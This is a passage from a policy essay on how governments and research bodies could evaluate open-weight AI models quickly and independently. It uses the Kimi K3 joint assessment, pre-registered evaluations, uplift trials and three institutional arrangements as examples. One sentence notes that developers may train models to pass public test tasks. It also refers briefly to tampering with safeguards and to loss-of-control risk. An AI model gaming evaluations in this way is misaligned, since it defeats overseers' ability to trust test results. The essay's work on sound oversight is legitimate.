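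Secrecy also slows the science. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. She is writing about the risk that humans lose control of AI, where researchers have no settled methods. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about open-weight models, and want openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. Most research on open release, including nearly all of it on prices, adoption and benefits, contains nothing hazardous, so the panel should never need to see it.

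### Working fast enough

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is the best example of speed so far. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, four days before that deadline. They could move this quickly because both institutes had permanent staff, and they used existing tests and existing results for rival models.

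The institutes worked quickly, but the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability was less precise than for other models. They called the work preliminary. Because outsiders can query a hosted model but not modify it, the assessment could not show how well the safeguards would survive tampering after release. There is also no sign that the results could have changed Moonshot's plans.

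Before a release, only the developer can give outside testers the weights they need to run tampering evaluations. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its closed models before launch since GPT-4. An open-weight developer has more reason to do the same because it can't correct a mistake after release. It could let testers work on its own machines so that the weights stay there. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models should require testing before release at a lower level of ability than closed ones, which would also start testing earlier.

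Evaluators can save more time by choosing the tasks, number of attempts, comparison models and method of analysis before the model to be tested exists. Lodging these choices with a third party at that stage also protects evaluators from the charge that they picked tests to make a foreign model look dangerous or a domestic one look safe. Some tasks have to stay private and change regularly, or developers will train for them.

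Trials with people could use the same approach. Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid treatments enrolled its first patient in March 2020, nine days after its designers drafted the protocol, and about three months later it showed that a cheap steroid reduced deaths. It used existing hospital staff and could add new treatments while it was running. An uplift trial could likewise get ethical approval once, keep a pool of volunteers, and add each important new model as another group. Several models could share one comparison group, which would cut recruitment, but only if everyone were tested at about the same time, because the search engine the comparison group uses may be much more helpful in 2028 than in 2026.

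Haste can also lower quality. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site, and six in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the researchers described this limitation in their own report. A longer visit or a larger team would have reduced the problem.

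University teams could move faster if funders approved teams before choosing projects. Fast Grants, a private fund for Covid research that started in 2020, promised decisions within 48 hours. A public funder could approve twenty teams, checking their finances, ethics procedures and conflicts of interest once. When a notable model appeared, any of these teams could submit a two-page plan and have the money within two weeks. Such a list would favour established groups, so the funder should reopen it every year and keep some money for newcomers.

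### Three possible arrangements

A government could put this work in its own institute, an arm's-length body modelled on HEI, or an international consortium. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each would work.

| | Government institute | Arm's-length research body | International consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Strong from companies, weak from ministers | Strong from both if the rules hold | No single minister can easily bury a shared result |
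| Access to closed models | Best today | Has to negotiate, unless a law requires access | Varies by member |
| Speed | Days to weeks | Months at first, faster with permanent staff | Fast between close partners, slow if everyone must agree |
| Secrecy | Can handle classified material, but may withhold too much | Needs a secure facility and vetted staff | Only as secure as its weakest member |

Government institutes have the strongest record. They tested Kimi K3 in a week, they can see intelligence about who might misuse a model, and companies already lend them unfiltered versions. The DeepSeek-R1 case is the main argument against relying on them alone, because officials had a result within days but could leave it unpublished for months. An institute that reported only on risks could also give ministers a one-sided picture, even if every report were accurate.

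An arm's-length body would be better placed to study harms and benefits together, and readers who distrust Nvidia, Anthropic or the government would have less reason to distrust it. It would suit slow, contentious work such as the large trials and the studies of crime and prices after release. But it couldn't compel anyone to cooperate. If the closed-model companies refused, it would lose the comparison it most needed. A sponsor could also threaten to withdraw, and setting up the body would take a long time.

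A consortium could build on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which the United States and nine other governments already share testing methods. Just Security proposes adding standing joint assessments among close partners, and argues that Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the results as American protectionism. If every partner held the results and had the right to publish them after a set period, one government's indecision could not keep them private. But members have different priorities. CFG notes that Britain's institute concentrates on frontier safety, while Singapore's seems more interested in particular applications. China, where most of the leading open-weight models come from, would have little reason to trust a group of American allies. A consortium of two or three institutes is therefore more realistic than a large one,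 at least for fast tests.

The strongest arrangement would probably have two or more institutes run the quick tests of each release and publish the results on a fixed date, while an arm's-length body ran the trials and the studies after release. The institutes could also run the closed models for outside teams that the body had approved. The companies would have to consent, and it is easiest to ask them now, while Anthropic and OpenAI are still negotiating the terms of their own assessments.
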